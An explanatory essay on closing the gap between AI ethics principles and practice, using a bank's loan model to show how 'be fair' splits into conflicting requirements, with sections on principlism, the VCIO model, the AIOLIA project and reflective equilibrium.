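# Putting AI ethics principles into practice through repeated oversight and review

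## AI ethics principles and the trouble with applying them

An AI ethics principle is a general statement of an ethical aim for artificial intelligence that does not by itself settle what to do in a particular case. Most fit in a sentence. For example, one of the six in Microsoft's *Principles and approach* is "AI systems should treat all people fairly". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, uses wordier principles. In *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, the OECD says that those who build and run AI should "commit to transparency and responsible disclosure" and be "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems". The OECD adopted its list in May 2019, updated it in May 2024 and counts 47 adherents.

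Few people object to statements like these, but acting on them is difficult. An organisation that takes its principles seriously has to turn them into instructions that its staff can follow and someone else can check, then review the results and correct what goes wrong. Researchers use the term "principles-to-practice gap" for the difference between the principles an organisation declares and what its staff and systems do. They have complained about this gap for years, and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) still traces it to frameworks that rarely give operational detail about preparing data, shaping a model's behaviour or monitoring a system after release.

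### Who writes the principles, and how many sets there are

In a much-cited early count, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Most of the rest came from universities, intergovernmental bodies, non-profits and professional associations, with one each from a federation of trade unions and a political party. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

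By April 2020, Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, had counted more than 160 AI ethics guidelines. They were writing for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. Its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* now lists 167 and will not grow, because the group had no dedicated funding for it and stopped taking submissions in April 2024. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, still give the figure as "over 160". Other collections are larger. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, analysed 200 documents from 37 countries, and Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics*, considered 730 and kept 436. The Council of Europe's list had 595 entries when Gornet and colleagues compared it with theirs, though it mixes charters with laws, technical standards and other material.

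Each team counted by its own rules, so these totals can't show growth over time. Gornet and colleagues kept only final, English-language, non-binding documents that an earlier survey had cited, so their 436 leaves out anything the earlier surveys missed. Corrêa and colleagues date almost two thirds of their sample to the years 2017 to 2019, and 61 of the 200 documents to 2018 alone. These figures probably overstate the decline after 2019, because one of their two main sources, the AlgorithmWatch inventory, was last updated in April 2020. Still, hundreds of sets of principles exist, and a great many date from the last few years of the 2010s.

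Very few AI ethics documents are binding or enforceable. Haas and Gießler found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of their 160-odd documents. In the sample that Corrêa and colleagues studied, 98% of the documents proposed guidelines without legal obligation, and 2% offered practical means of implementation, such as a self-assessment survey or an algorithm for reducing bias. Binding rules are also rare among the most influential issuers. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) covers 13 documents that bodies such as the EU, the OECD and the UN published between 2018 and August 2025, and the EU's AI Act is the only regulation among them.

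It is also often unclear who should apply the principles. Of the 84 documents in the 2019 count, 27 addressed several audiences, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff, and 13 named no audience. Only three specifically addressed developers or designers outside the issuing organisation. Software is a newer audience. Developers now write configuration files to steer the AI agents that write their code, and *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) found at least one ethics-related statement in 39.4% of 40,079 such files. Repositories that included any principles had a median of only two.

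### Five themes, and how much agreement they represent

Researchers often sum up this material under five themes. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) arrived at these themes by sorting 47 principles from six prominent documents under the four headings of medical ethics and one they added.

Beneficence means doing good, which some of the documents extend beyond people to other sentient creatures or to the planet. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, and Floridi and colleagues include privacy, security and warnings about an AI arms race under it. In medicine, autonomy is a patient's right to decide about treatment. For AI, they take it to mean that people can choose which decisions to hand to a machine and can take those decisions back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Justice covers discrimination, the sharing of AI's benefits and the protection of existing arrangements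 such as social insurance. They added a fifth principle, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, think the same five principles can summarise the 160-odd documents in the AlgorithmWatch inventory. Jobin and colleagues, who drew their categories from the documents they reviewed, found a different top five: transparency (in 73 of 84 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Much of the difference comes from how the themes are grouped. Floridi and colleagues roughly combine transparency and responsibility under explicability, and they put privacy under non-maleficence. Some of the difference is substantive, because beneficence appeared in 41 of the 84 documents and freedom or autonomy in 34, so more than half lack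 each of those themes. No principle appeared in all 84.

Documents that endorse the same principle can also differ on what it means. Corrêa and colleagues repeat an example about privacy from an earlier survey. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards allows AI to gather information about people beyond what they have consented to, while an Indian strategy paper calls for the public to understand enough to give effective consent. The OECD tried to avoid this sort of problem by not using the word "ethics". The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* explains that ethics depend on values that vary between cultures, so the organisation preferred more specific terms such as fairness and transparency. But Jobin and colleagues found that documents also differ on the meaning of fairness, which they variously describe as the absence of bias, respect for diversity, equality, a right to challenge a decision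 or obtain redress, and fair access to data or to the benefits of AI.

### The medical model

The resemblance to medical ethics matters because medicine has worked from similar principles for decades. In its approach, called principlism, people reason from a few mid-level principles. In each case, they specify the principles by narrowing them to fit the context, and balance them by deciding which gives way, and how far, when two conflict.

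In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) recounts how principlism arose after research scandals. Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. In the United States, the Tuskegee Syphilis Study, whose researchers left Black men untreated to follow the course of the disease, was among the abuses that prompted the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978. The older Hippocratic tradition had concentrated on the doctor's duty to help and not harm. Ethicists came to see this as inadequate and wanted explicit principles by which anyone could recognise an unacceptable experiment or clinical practice. According to Mittelstadt, doctors rarely cite those principles when treating patients. They work from hospital policies and precedents that already incorporate the principles, and ethics committees, licensing boards and malpractice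 law support those policies. AI development has little of this support, which is the main reason Mittelstadt doubts that the approach will transfer.

### "Be fair" at a bank

Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of its past borrowers. The model estimates each new applicant's chance of repayment, and the bank lends to people whose estimate is above a cut-off. The bank has also published a set of principles, including "be fair".

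Microsoft uses a similar example to teach developers its own fairness principle. *Understand Responsible AI* says a loan-approval model should decide "without bias", where bias might be based on gender, ethnicity or other factors that give some group an unfair advantage or disadvantage. Naming gender and ethnicity helps a little, but the explanation is otherwise circular because it defines "fair" in terms of "unfair".

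An engineer who has only the principle to go on could defend several quite different pieces of work:

- Delete sex and ethnicity from the data, and accept that an applicant's postcode or occupation may carry much of the same information.
- Keep those columns, and adjust the model until the bank approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- Aim for equal mistakes, so that people who would have repaid run the same risk of refusal whichever group they belong to.
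- Leave the model alone and build a way for people to appeal against a refusal.

Someone could sincerely call any of these fair, and a model can pass one of the tests while failing another. The engineer would also have to guess which groups count, how large a gap between them matters and how much profit the bank would give up to close it. The bank's privacy principle can also conflict with fairness. Checking how the model treats ethnic groups is much easier if the bank has data on applicants' ethnicity, which some applicants would rather not hand over. Jobin and colleagues point to the same conflict in the guidelines they read, between collecting larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias and giving people more control over their data.

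Reading the principle more carefully will not help the engineer, because the principle leaves open a series of decisions that somebody has to make. At most banks, an engineer has no particular authority to make them.

### From principle to requirement

Mittelstadt describes the missing work as moving from high-level principles to mid-level norms and then to low-level requirements. A norm is narrower than a principle and says who must do or avoid what in a kind of situation. For example, the bank might adopt the norm that the lending team must not let an applicant's sex affect the chance of getting a loan that the applicant could repay. A requirement is a norm concrete enough that someone can check whether a given system or team meets it. In this case, the bank might require the team to run the model before release on past borrowers who repaid, compare how often it would have refused men and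 women, and keep the difference below a limit the bank has written down. Someone outside the team with access to the data could check whether the team had done this.

The requirement cannot be deduced from "be fair". Someone had to choose sex as the characteristic to test, wrongful refusals rather than approval rates as the measure, and the limit itself. Mittelstadt argues that each step from principle to norm to requirement needs its own justification, because wide agreement on a principle does not extend to what people derive from it. Everyone at the bank can endorse fairness and still have good grounds to dispute the limit.

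Principles are still useful. Morley and colleagues compare them to a country's constitution, which provides a foundation, while more specific legislation supplies details such as the rules for medical appliances.

Requirements, like legislation, need to be amended. The review cycle is the repeated sequence of specifying, applying, reviewing and revising. At the bank, specifying means writing the norm and the requirement, and applying means building and running the model under them. Reviewing means comparing the results with the requirement and asking whether the requirement still captures what the bank meant by fairness. Revising may change the model, the requirement or, more rarely, the principle. Morley and colleagues object to developers treating an ethics tool as a test to pass once and forget. At a minimum, they want evaluation at three points: when a team decides whether it is developing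 the right system, while it checks that it is developing the system in the right way, and after deployment, when the system may have stopped working as it should.

### Overseeing the organisation

A cycle like this depends on oversight, in which people who can demand information and changes examine a system or team. In writing about AI, "oversight" also commonly refers to a human operator watching what a system does. Floridi and colleagues describe people as "in the loop" when they take part in a process and "on the loop" when they at least remain in control of it. The OECD uses "oversight" in a similar sense when its principles list "capacity for human agency and oversight" among the safeguards that those who build and run AI should put in place.

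The bank could oversee both its lending system's individual outputs and its own conduct. A loan officer can check the outputs by reading each refusal before it goes out and reversing it if necessary. Overseeing the bank's conduct, which is what a review cycle needs, takes a committee that can ask why the bank chose its cut-off, inspect the test results and delay the release. The loan officer cannot replace that committee. Each refusal may look reasonable on its own even when the model turns away far more creditworthy women than men, because the pattern shows only when someone looks at the files together. An officer who did notice the pattern would usually have no power to change the model.

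## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be checked

Medical ethicists have argued for decades about how to narrow a principle such as "be fair" into something a committee can check. Writers on AI have borrowed their two main methods, specification and balancing.

### Specification

The philosopher Henry Richardson gave an influential account of specification in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). Someone specifies a norm, which for Richardson can be a broad principle or a narrower rule, by adding clauses about who must act, towards whom, when, where, why and by what means. In *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation*, van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues (2018) explain that the narrower version must keep the moral force of the general one and should fit as well as possible with the other commitments of the people deciding.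 Several versions may meet both conditions, and there is no formula for choosing between them.

Richardson's example is a newborn with severe malformations, whose parents want the doctors to withhold food and water so that the child can die. In van der Wilt and colleagues' shortened version, three commitments bear on the case. Generally, it is wrong to kill innocent people, doctors should respect parents' reasonable choices about their children, and doctors should act in the best interests of those in their care. The people deciding might ask why persons deserve respect. If their answer is that persons are self-conscious, they can narrow the ban on killing to people who are self-conscious or could become so. If the medical evidence shows that this child almost certainly could never become self-conscious, the ban no longer rules out what the parents want. If some self-conscious life is possible,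 they could instead narrow the second commitment, so that doctors respect parents' choices only when those choices respect the child's rights.

Whether the child lives can therefore depend on one added clause. Many people would deny that self-consciousness is what makes killing wrong, and they would not be misreading the original ban.

The method works the same way in the case that interests van der Wilt and colleagues most. Researchers had tested four new blood thinners on patients in their early seventies, most of them men, so doctors knew little about the risk of bleeding in premenopausal women. A rule that the benefits of joining a trial should outweigh the harms seems to keep these women out of further trials. The proposed solution is to limit the rule to participants "who are not altruistically motivated", so that a woman who understands the risk could volunteer for the sake of later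 patients.

### Balancing

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the textbook that sets out the most widely followed version of principlism. *Compassionate Principlism* repeats their example of balancing. A doctor has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She considers how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go another time and whether a colleague could take the patient. If the patient will probably die without her, she stays.

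*On value compatibility* quotes Beauchamp and Childress recommending specification for turning accepted norms into policies, and balancing for reaching judgements in particular cases. At the bank, writing a rule about which data the lending model may use would be specification. Deciding how much to tell one refused applicant about a fraud check, when a full answer might help fraudsters, would be balancing.

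Philosophers disagree about how much balancing anyone should do. Richardson, quoted in Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024), complains that balancing by intuition suffers from "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". Beauchamp and Childress relied on balancing in the first few editions of their book. According to Furlan, they later switched to making principles more specific so that fewer conflicts arise, and kept balancing for the conflicts that remain. Beauchamp defends this remaining use of balancing in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, arguing that every field with conflicting principles needs judgement, and that a judgement is not arbitrary so long as it stays within what the principles demand.

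Specifying a principle can sometimes remove its conflict with other values. *On value compatibility* discusses the principle of equal moral concern in sharing out COVID-19 vaccines. Equality could mean, for example, equal spending per person, equal access for equal need or equal health, and only some of these readings are compatible with the other values at stake. But Beauchamp and Childress doubt that any moral theory has ever produced a fully specified set of norms even for health care, so some balancing will remain. Specification also helps an organisation that wants its work checked, because a reviewer can read a written clause before anyone applies it but has nothing to read when an engineer balances principles privately.

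### When a trade-off is justified

Beauchamp and Childress also set conditions that any balancing must meet. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, summarise them for AI developers, who may override one ethical aim in favour of another only if:

1. they can give a stronger justification for the aim they favour;
2. overriding the other aim has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose;
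3. no morally preferable alternative exists;
4. they infringe the overridden aim as little as the purpose allows;
5. they minimise the negative effects;
6. they treat everyone affected impartially.

Suppose the bank wants to ask applicants their ethnicity to test its model for discrimination, which would intrude on their privacy. The plan has no realistic chance of working if hardly anyone answers. The bank should also look for a better alternative, such as testing the model on volunteers. If it goes ahead, it can reduce the intrusion by storing the answers where loan officers cannot see them and deleting them after the test. These are largely practical matters, and a reviewer could check most of them. Justifying the plan is harder, because the bank has to say why detecting discrimination matters more than the wishes of applicants who would rather not be asked.

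Sanderson and colleagues accept that the conditions leave a lot to developers' judgement. Two teams could settle the same conflict differently if one justifies its trade-offs by the total benefit to everyone and the other gives priority to whoever is worst off. In one example, about logging in to bank accounts, adding face images to voice recordings raises accuracy by 10% but uses more personal data. Replacing an older statistical model with a neural network adds 5% but makes the system harder to explain. The developers still have to judge how much privacy a given gain in accuracy is worth. Sanderson and colleagues therefore want developers to look for such tensions early, decide how much weight each aim gets, and write down the reasons for each trade-off. A reviewer could then at least see how a team reached its answer.

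### The VCIO model: from a value to an observable

*From Principles to Practice* (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2020), a report from a German foundation, offers a more structured method. Its VCIO model has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general ethical concern, similar to what other documents call a principle. The report works through transparency, accountability and justice. The last is closest to the bank's "be fair".

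Criteria define when a value is fulfilled or violated. For justice, they include assessing possible sources of bias, considering social justice and having "participatory procedures". Nobody can directly observe whether an organisation's procedures are participatory enough, so each criterion has indicators, which are questions. One is whether a mechanism exists to include the groups that the system affects. The observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. For this question, they are that the organisation includes those groups regularly, that it included them only once (for example, at the beginning), and that it has no such mechanism.

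A reviewer could read the minutes of the bank's meetings with borrowers and choose one of those three answers, but the bank still wouldn't know whether it had done enough. An observable becomes a requirement when someone sets the lowest acceptable answer, and Bertelsmann Stiftung deliberately leaves this to regulators and users. It proposes rating systems in the same way everywhere and letting the minimum rating depend on the risk of each application. The ratings would appear on a label like the energy-efficiency label on a fridge. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, has since published the model as a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, which could form the basis of a trust label for products.

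The lower levels do not follow logically from the higher ones. Bertelsmann Stiftung gives the example of a lake where everyone wants good water. For people who drink from the lake, that means good drinking water, while for people who fish there it means water that feeds the fish. Phosphate is a sensible indicator for both, but a low concentration suits the drinkers better than the fish. Setting a phosphate target therefore also means deciding between the drinkers and the fishers. The foundation concludes that people have to argue about values again at every level.

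In its own table for justice, for example, one of the best possible answers about bias is that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". In lending, demographic parity means approving the same share of each group. Equality of odds means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and that the same is true of people who would not repay. Equality of opportunity requires this only for people who would repay. Simple arithmetic shows that a bank may be unable to meet all three conditions at once.

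### Three meanings of a fair loan

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 60% of applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 40% would. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approved, and would repay | 480 | 320 |
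| Approved, but would not repay | 80 | 120 |
| Total approved | 560 | 440 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 44% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 85.7% | 72.7% |

Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of those people that the model approves, and f the share it approves of those who would not repay. Then:

approval rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

share of approved applicants who repay = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

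For group A, the approval rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the share of approved applicants who repay is 0.48 ÷ 0.56 = 0.857. For group B, the approval rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the share of approved applicants who repay is 0.32 ÷ 0.44 = 0.727.

"Be fair" could mean any of three requirements. Under equal approval, the bank approves the same share of each group, and the model fails by 12 percentage points. Under equal errors, t and f are the same for both groups, and the model passes exactly. Under equal repayment, approved applicants from both groups are equally likely to repay, and the model fails by 13 points.

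No model can meet all three when 60% of one group and 40% of the other are able to repay. If t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between the approval rates is the difference in p multiplied by (t − f), which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. That gap closes only if t equals f. Such a model would be useless for lending, because it would be as likely to approve someone who would default as someone who would repay. It would also fail equal repayment, because the approved applicants would repay at the same rates as their groups, 60% and 40%.

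Better predictions do not solve the problem either. A perfect model would approve only the 600 people in group A and the 400 in group B who would repay. It would meet the requirements for equal errors and equal repayment, but the gap in approval rates would grow from 12 points to 20.

The bank could have both equal approval and equal repayment if it gave up equal errors. For instance, it could approve 500 people from each group, of whom 400 would repay. Group B has only 400 people who would repay, so the model would have to approve all of them. In group A, it would have to turn away 200 of the 600 people who would repay, or a third.

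So if repayment rates differ between groups, no bank can truthfully give that best answer in the Bertelsmann Stiftung table for a useful lending model. The foundation describes its tables as work in progress, not detailed enough for direct use, and another of its indicators covers whether anyone has identified and assessed trade-offs. But a reviewer who applied the table as it stands would mark the bank down for not meeting a standard that no useful model could meet.

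A requirement usually allows some difference between groups, and the size of that allowance affects whether a model passes. If the bank allows gaps of up to 15 points, the original model passes all three tests. With a limit of 10 points, it fails two of them.

### Does agreement on the principle justify the requirement?

Mittelstadt thinks that each step from a principle to a requirement needs its own justification. One reason is that fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", which people can sincerely and reasonably interpret in different ways because their political and philosophical beliefs differ. People don't notice the disagreement while they are discussing the principle, only when somebody has to build something. There is also no accepted ranking of principles that would settle it.

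The loan example strongly supports this argument. Each of the three requirements is a reasonable interpretation of "be fair", but the bank cannot meet all three. Agreeing on the principle therefore cannot justify all of them, and it gives no reason to prefer one.

People could have good reasons for each choice. Someone who thinks group B repays less often because employers have underpaid its members might want equal approval, so that the bank does not add to the disadvantage. An applicant who would repay has most to gain from equal errors. A debt adviser might care most about equal repayment, because 27% of group B's approved borrowers will default, compared with 14% of group A's, and a default can ruin the borrower.

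The example also shows that "be fair" can rule out some models, even though it doesn't choose among the rest. A model could approve 80% of the people in group A who would repay but only 40% of those in group B, while still approving 20% of the people in each group who would not repay. The approval rates would then be 56% for group A and 28% for group B, and the shares of approved applicants who repay would be 85.7% and 57.1%. That model fails all three requirements by a wide margin, so people who disagree about what fairness means can still agree that the bank should not use it.

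The facts can help to settle the choice. If the bank used to charge group B higher interest, for example, that may have caused some of the defaults in its records, in which case 40% would understate how many of today's applicants would repay on equal terms. But which facts are relevant depends on the norms that people bring to the case, as van der Wilt and colleagues point out about medical cases. The history of group B's wages matters a lot to someone who thinks the bank should help to correct past injustice, and much less to someone who thinks it should only predict repayment accurately.

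Ease of checking is also a poor reason to choose one of the three requirements, because the choice is a moral one. Equal approval is the easiest to check, since the bank can calculate approval rates from its own files on the day it makes its decisions. To compare repayment, it has to wait for loans to run their course. Equal errors is the hardest to check, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can test the model on past borrowers, but its staff chose to lend to those people, who may differ from current applicants.

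Combining many checks into one grade requires more choices. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, extend the VCIO model by adding principles between values and criteria, and use its grades from A to G. Some indicators are necessary conditions, so a bad enough answer on one means the system fails the whole criterion. In one invented case, a robot that searches for radioactive hazards gets a D for its protection against attacks, where C is the minimum. With the same measurements, the robot's grade for the value of well-being is B if the failure counts only against that criterion, but D if it also counts against the value itself.

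Martin and colleagues think the right decision depends on what the system is for. In their hypothetical example, the robot detects people of colour 50% of the time and other people 95%. Since lives may depend on it, they argue that this failure should be enough to give the robot a low grade for justice as a whole. A face-swapping app might also fail on non-discrimination because it gives worse results when the two faces differ in skin colour. They suggest that if the app is for private entertainment, its other scores could reasonably offset this failure, provided the low score for non-discrimination stays visible. Someone could reasonably be stricter with the app, but they would need to argue about the app rather than the principle.

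### AIOLIA: starting from six uses of AI

If every context needs its own choices, it makes sense to start from particular contexts. AIOLIA, an EU-funded research project, did this with partners from industry and universities. Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, report on its six European use cases:

- software that helps doctors read chest X-rays and plan repairs to the aorta;
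- a tool that suggests possible hazards to engineers who check the safety of car software;
- a platform that estimates how easily employees would fall for phishing emails;
- tools that help security staff find harmful or illegal content;
- chatbots that play a character or act as a personal assistant;
- deepfake video that lets therapy patients talk to a likeness of a dead relative or of someone who abused them.

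The project had already chosen principles (usually three) for each use case. Between July and October 2025, the partners divided each principle into components and proposed practical measures for each one. They had to define every component, explain why it mattered, give sources and record any disagreement about including it. For each measure, they described how to carry it out, how someone could verify it, what might get in the way and what could happen if nobody did it. From November 2025 to January 2026, they compared the use cases and checked the results.

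Bayerl and colleagues ended up with 12 principles, 37 components and 175 measures (101 technical and 74 organisational). They illustrate the steps with transparency, whose components are traceability, explainability and communication. The measures for traceability include keeping logs, labelling data and writing documentation. A final check might show that these measures are not enough without an organisational one, such as a governance body that guides how the organisation buys and deploys AI.

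The project compared its principles with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2020. ALTAI groups a long list of questions under seven headings. The headings are called "requirements", although they are as general as most principles. One question is whether an organisation has measures for continuously assessing the quality of its input data. Bayerl and colleagues object that organisations still have to work out what those measures should be, which ones are sufficient and how to tell whether they work.

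Five of AIOLIA's 12 principles closely match an ALTAI heading: robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and accountability. The other seven differ from the list. The use-case teams split ALTAI's single heading for human agency and oversight into human oversight, user autonomy, and the risk that people rely too much on AI and lose their skills. The team working on harmful content made freedom of expression a separate principle. The medical and therapy teams preferred "non-maleficence" for concerns that ALTAI covers under technical safety.

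The chatbot team's principles have similar names to ALTAI's, but two of them have different meanings. The team's "safety" principle is mainly about protecting users, while ALTAI is more concerned with the safety of the system. Its "well-being" principle covers the individual user, while ALTAI's heading covers society and the environment. These differences make sense for a product that people confide in, and a company that relied only on ALTAI's headings could easily overlook them.

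Bayerl and colleagues take the overlap with ALTAI as a sign that established frameworks reflect practitioners' concerns well. The project drew its initial principles partly from ALTAI and similar documents, which weakens this evidence. The differences are more informative because the partners had to move away from their starting point to reach them.

The partners also could not keep the principles separate. Auditability was a component of reliability, non-maleficence and accountability, and some teams treated transparency as a principle while others made it part of non-discrimination. One heading in the document reads "A tidy principle-based framework is an illusion". The overlap makes little difference to a bank that keeps good audit logs, because the logs are the same whichever principle they fall under. It would matter more for a label that grades each principle separately, since one weakness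 could lower several grades or only one.

The choice of participants also affected the measures. The team studying the phishing platform noted that data scientists tend to favour technical solutions and lawyers tend to favour governance. Human oversight, which only the car-safety team chose as a principle, ended up with eight technical measures and no organisational ones.

The 175 measures are proposals, some for systems still in development. AIOLIA has not shown that they make any system more ethical, and Bayerl and colleagues warn that an organisation could carry out all of them without having "solved" ethics.

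### Four tasks for engineers and reviewers

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, have turned AIOLIA's material into a training course for engineers, members of research ethics committees, policymakers and students. They cite a survey in which practitioners had particular difficulty translating ethical aims into design measures. The course divides that work into four tasks:

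1. Issue identification: participants use a checklist to find the features of a system that raise ethical concerns, and pick out the most serious.
2. Requirement mapping: they connect each concern to one or more of ALTAI's seven headings, and explain why it matters.
3. Measure selection: they choose and rank technical or organisational measures, with the help of a portfolio that comes largely from AIOLIA.
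4. Tension identification: they look for measures that serve one aim at the expense of another, consider alternatives and justify any trade-off that remains. Audit logs, for instance, improve accountability but can put privacy at risk.

Participants in early trials struggled to map the issues they had found to a heading. Often more than one heading fits. Profiling employees' behaviour could come under privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency, and Prégent and Grinbaum accept that the choice depends partly on the judgement of whoever does the mapping. They value the exercise because it makes people explain what is wrong. They know checklists can encourage box-ticking, so they have participants debate their choices in groups of up to seven and tell them that the portfolio is not a catalogue of correct solutions.

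The loan example shows two weaknesses in this sequence. Tensions come last, so groups discuss them only if they have time left in the 90-minute exercise. The course also has groups look for tensions between different headings, such as privacy and safety, but the bank's three requirements all fall under fairness. A group could notice that the model approves fewer applicants from group B, map the problem to fairness, choose equal approval as the remedy and find no conflict with any other heading. It would have completed all four tasks without learning that choosing equal approval meant giving up equal errors.

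## Why the translation has to be repeated

Suppose the bank's committee has compared the three meanings of a fair loan, chosen equal errors, set a limit and recorded its reasons. The engineers might expect that they now only have to meet the limit. The argument for reopening the requirement later has three premises:

1. A principle leaves several specifications open, so somebody has to choose one.
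2. Some effects of the choice show only when people use the system.
3. Systems, their users and social views change.

If these claims are true, a requirement that was reasonable when the committee wrote it will probably become wrong at some point, and nobody could have listed in advance all the ways that could happen.

### Objections to the argument

The loan example supports the first premise, though a critic might object that most professions have already made these choices. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, argue that professions have developed their own norms for particular roles. Lawyers may take their client's side, for example, and doctors may put their own patient ahead of other people. A bank could likewise start from lenders' existing codes of conduct and have fewer choices to make. But Asscher and Musolesi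 also point out that members of each profession disagree about its ethics, and that professional ethics change over time. The bank would still have to choose among several sets of norms, written by people who were probably not thinking about a model like this one.

Some of a system's effects show only in use, however carefully developers look for them beforehand. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, complain that audits and similar checks come "a moment too late", and want developers to think about a system's effects at every stage of a project. The bank should certainly do this, but it can't observe how people respond to a model it hasn't released. If applicants learn that the model favours people who have lived at one address for years, some will give their parents' address, and the model will become less accurate. It is hard to guess how many will do so, or in which group.

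If equal error rates were the right requirement last year, a swing in public opinion does not make them wrong. It is only a reason to check whether the critics have noticed something. But the facts can also change while everyone's views stay the same. Suppose a large employer closes, and the share of group B's applicants who would repay falls from 40% to 30%. Even if the model's error rates stay the same, it now approves 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of group B, against 56% of group A. The gap in approval rates has grown from 12 points to 18. A bank that had chosen equal approval, with a limit of 15 points, would now be breaking its own requirement without having changed anything.

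The bank could write its response to such changes into the requirement, for example by telling engineers to retrain the model whenever the gap passes 15 points. This works only for changes that someone has anticipated, and retraining may be the wrong response to a factory closure. But reopening requirements also causes problems, because engineers can't build to a rule that keeps changing and reviewers can't check whether they have followed it. So the bank needs some way to revise its requirements, but it doesn't follow that it should revise them often.

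Jafari and colleagues make the bolder claim that the principles-to-practice gap persists because people treat the relationship between value and responsibility as a trade-off to optimise, when it is a paradox that needs constant management. The translation would have to be repeated even if they were wrong, because a trade-off with a correct answer still has to be worked out again when the numbers change.

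### Reflective equilibrium

When a requirement gives a result that seems wrong, reviewers can change the requirement or conclude that the result only seemed wrong. Moral philosophers have a method for deciding, called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust principles and judgements about cases against each other until they cohere. John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

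Rawls starts from "considered judgements", the opinions people form when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. These judgements carry some weight at first, but people may end up revising any of them.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, people look for principles that match their existing judgements, and change those judgements only slightly. Two people who start out disagreeing can each reach a narrow equilibrium and still disagree. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred wide reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. They may have to change their minds a good deal as a result.

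An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, by Daniels, gives the example of rationing medical treatment by age. Many people first think that this is as bad as rationing by race. Then they notice that everyone ages, although people do not change race. A health service that treats the old differently from the young, consistently over everyone's lifetime, does not create inequalities between persons as rationing by race would. Some people conclude, to their own surprise, that rationing by age might sometimes be acceptable. Here they revise a judgement, but in other cases they might revise a principle.

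Daniels also requires background theories to have some support independent of the judgements in question. Suppose the committee believes that people in group B are bad risks, and its only reason is that refusing them has always seemed right. It can't then use that belief as evidence that the refusals were right.

### A refused applicant

The bank already has its norm about applicants' sex, and tests the model against it on past borrowers who repaid. Suppose the model passes this test and then refuses a nurse who recently went back to work, on full pay, after three years at home caring for her father. The model marked her down for the gap in her earnings, but it would have done the same to a man, so the refusal doesn't break the norm. The test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because loan officers used to turn away people with such gaps and the records contain very few of them. Still, everyone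 on the committee thinks the refusal was unfair.

To find out why, they change the details. Their judgement stays the same if the applicant is a man who was looking after his children, or someone who was ill for three years. They have less sympathy for a man who spent the time travelling, but he earns the same salary now, and the members who would refuse him can't give a reason. Those members drop their objection, and the group drafts a second norm, that the lending team must not count a past break in earnings against an applicant whose current income covers the repayments.

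So far, this is narrow reflective equilibrium. To widen it, the committee asks the bank's analysts what happened to the few past borrowers who had taken long breaks. Suppose they defaulted more often than other borrowers with the same income, mostly because they had used up their savings and couldn't pay an unexpected bill. A debt adviser adds that a default could leave the nurse worse off than a refusal. The committee might amend the norm so that the model may count low savings but not the break itself. It might also change its mind about the nurse. If she has savings, the refusal was unfair, but if she has none, the bank may have been right not to lend her the full amount.

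The new norm also needs a requirement. The engineers could take a sample of applications, add or remove a three-year break without changing anything else, and check that the estimated chance of repayment changes by less than a set amount. The committee was unlikely to think of this test by studying the words "be fair" without a case that its existing norm got wrong.

### Assurance cases and AI constitutions

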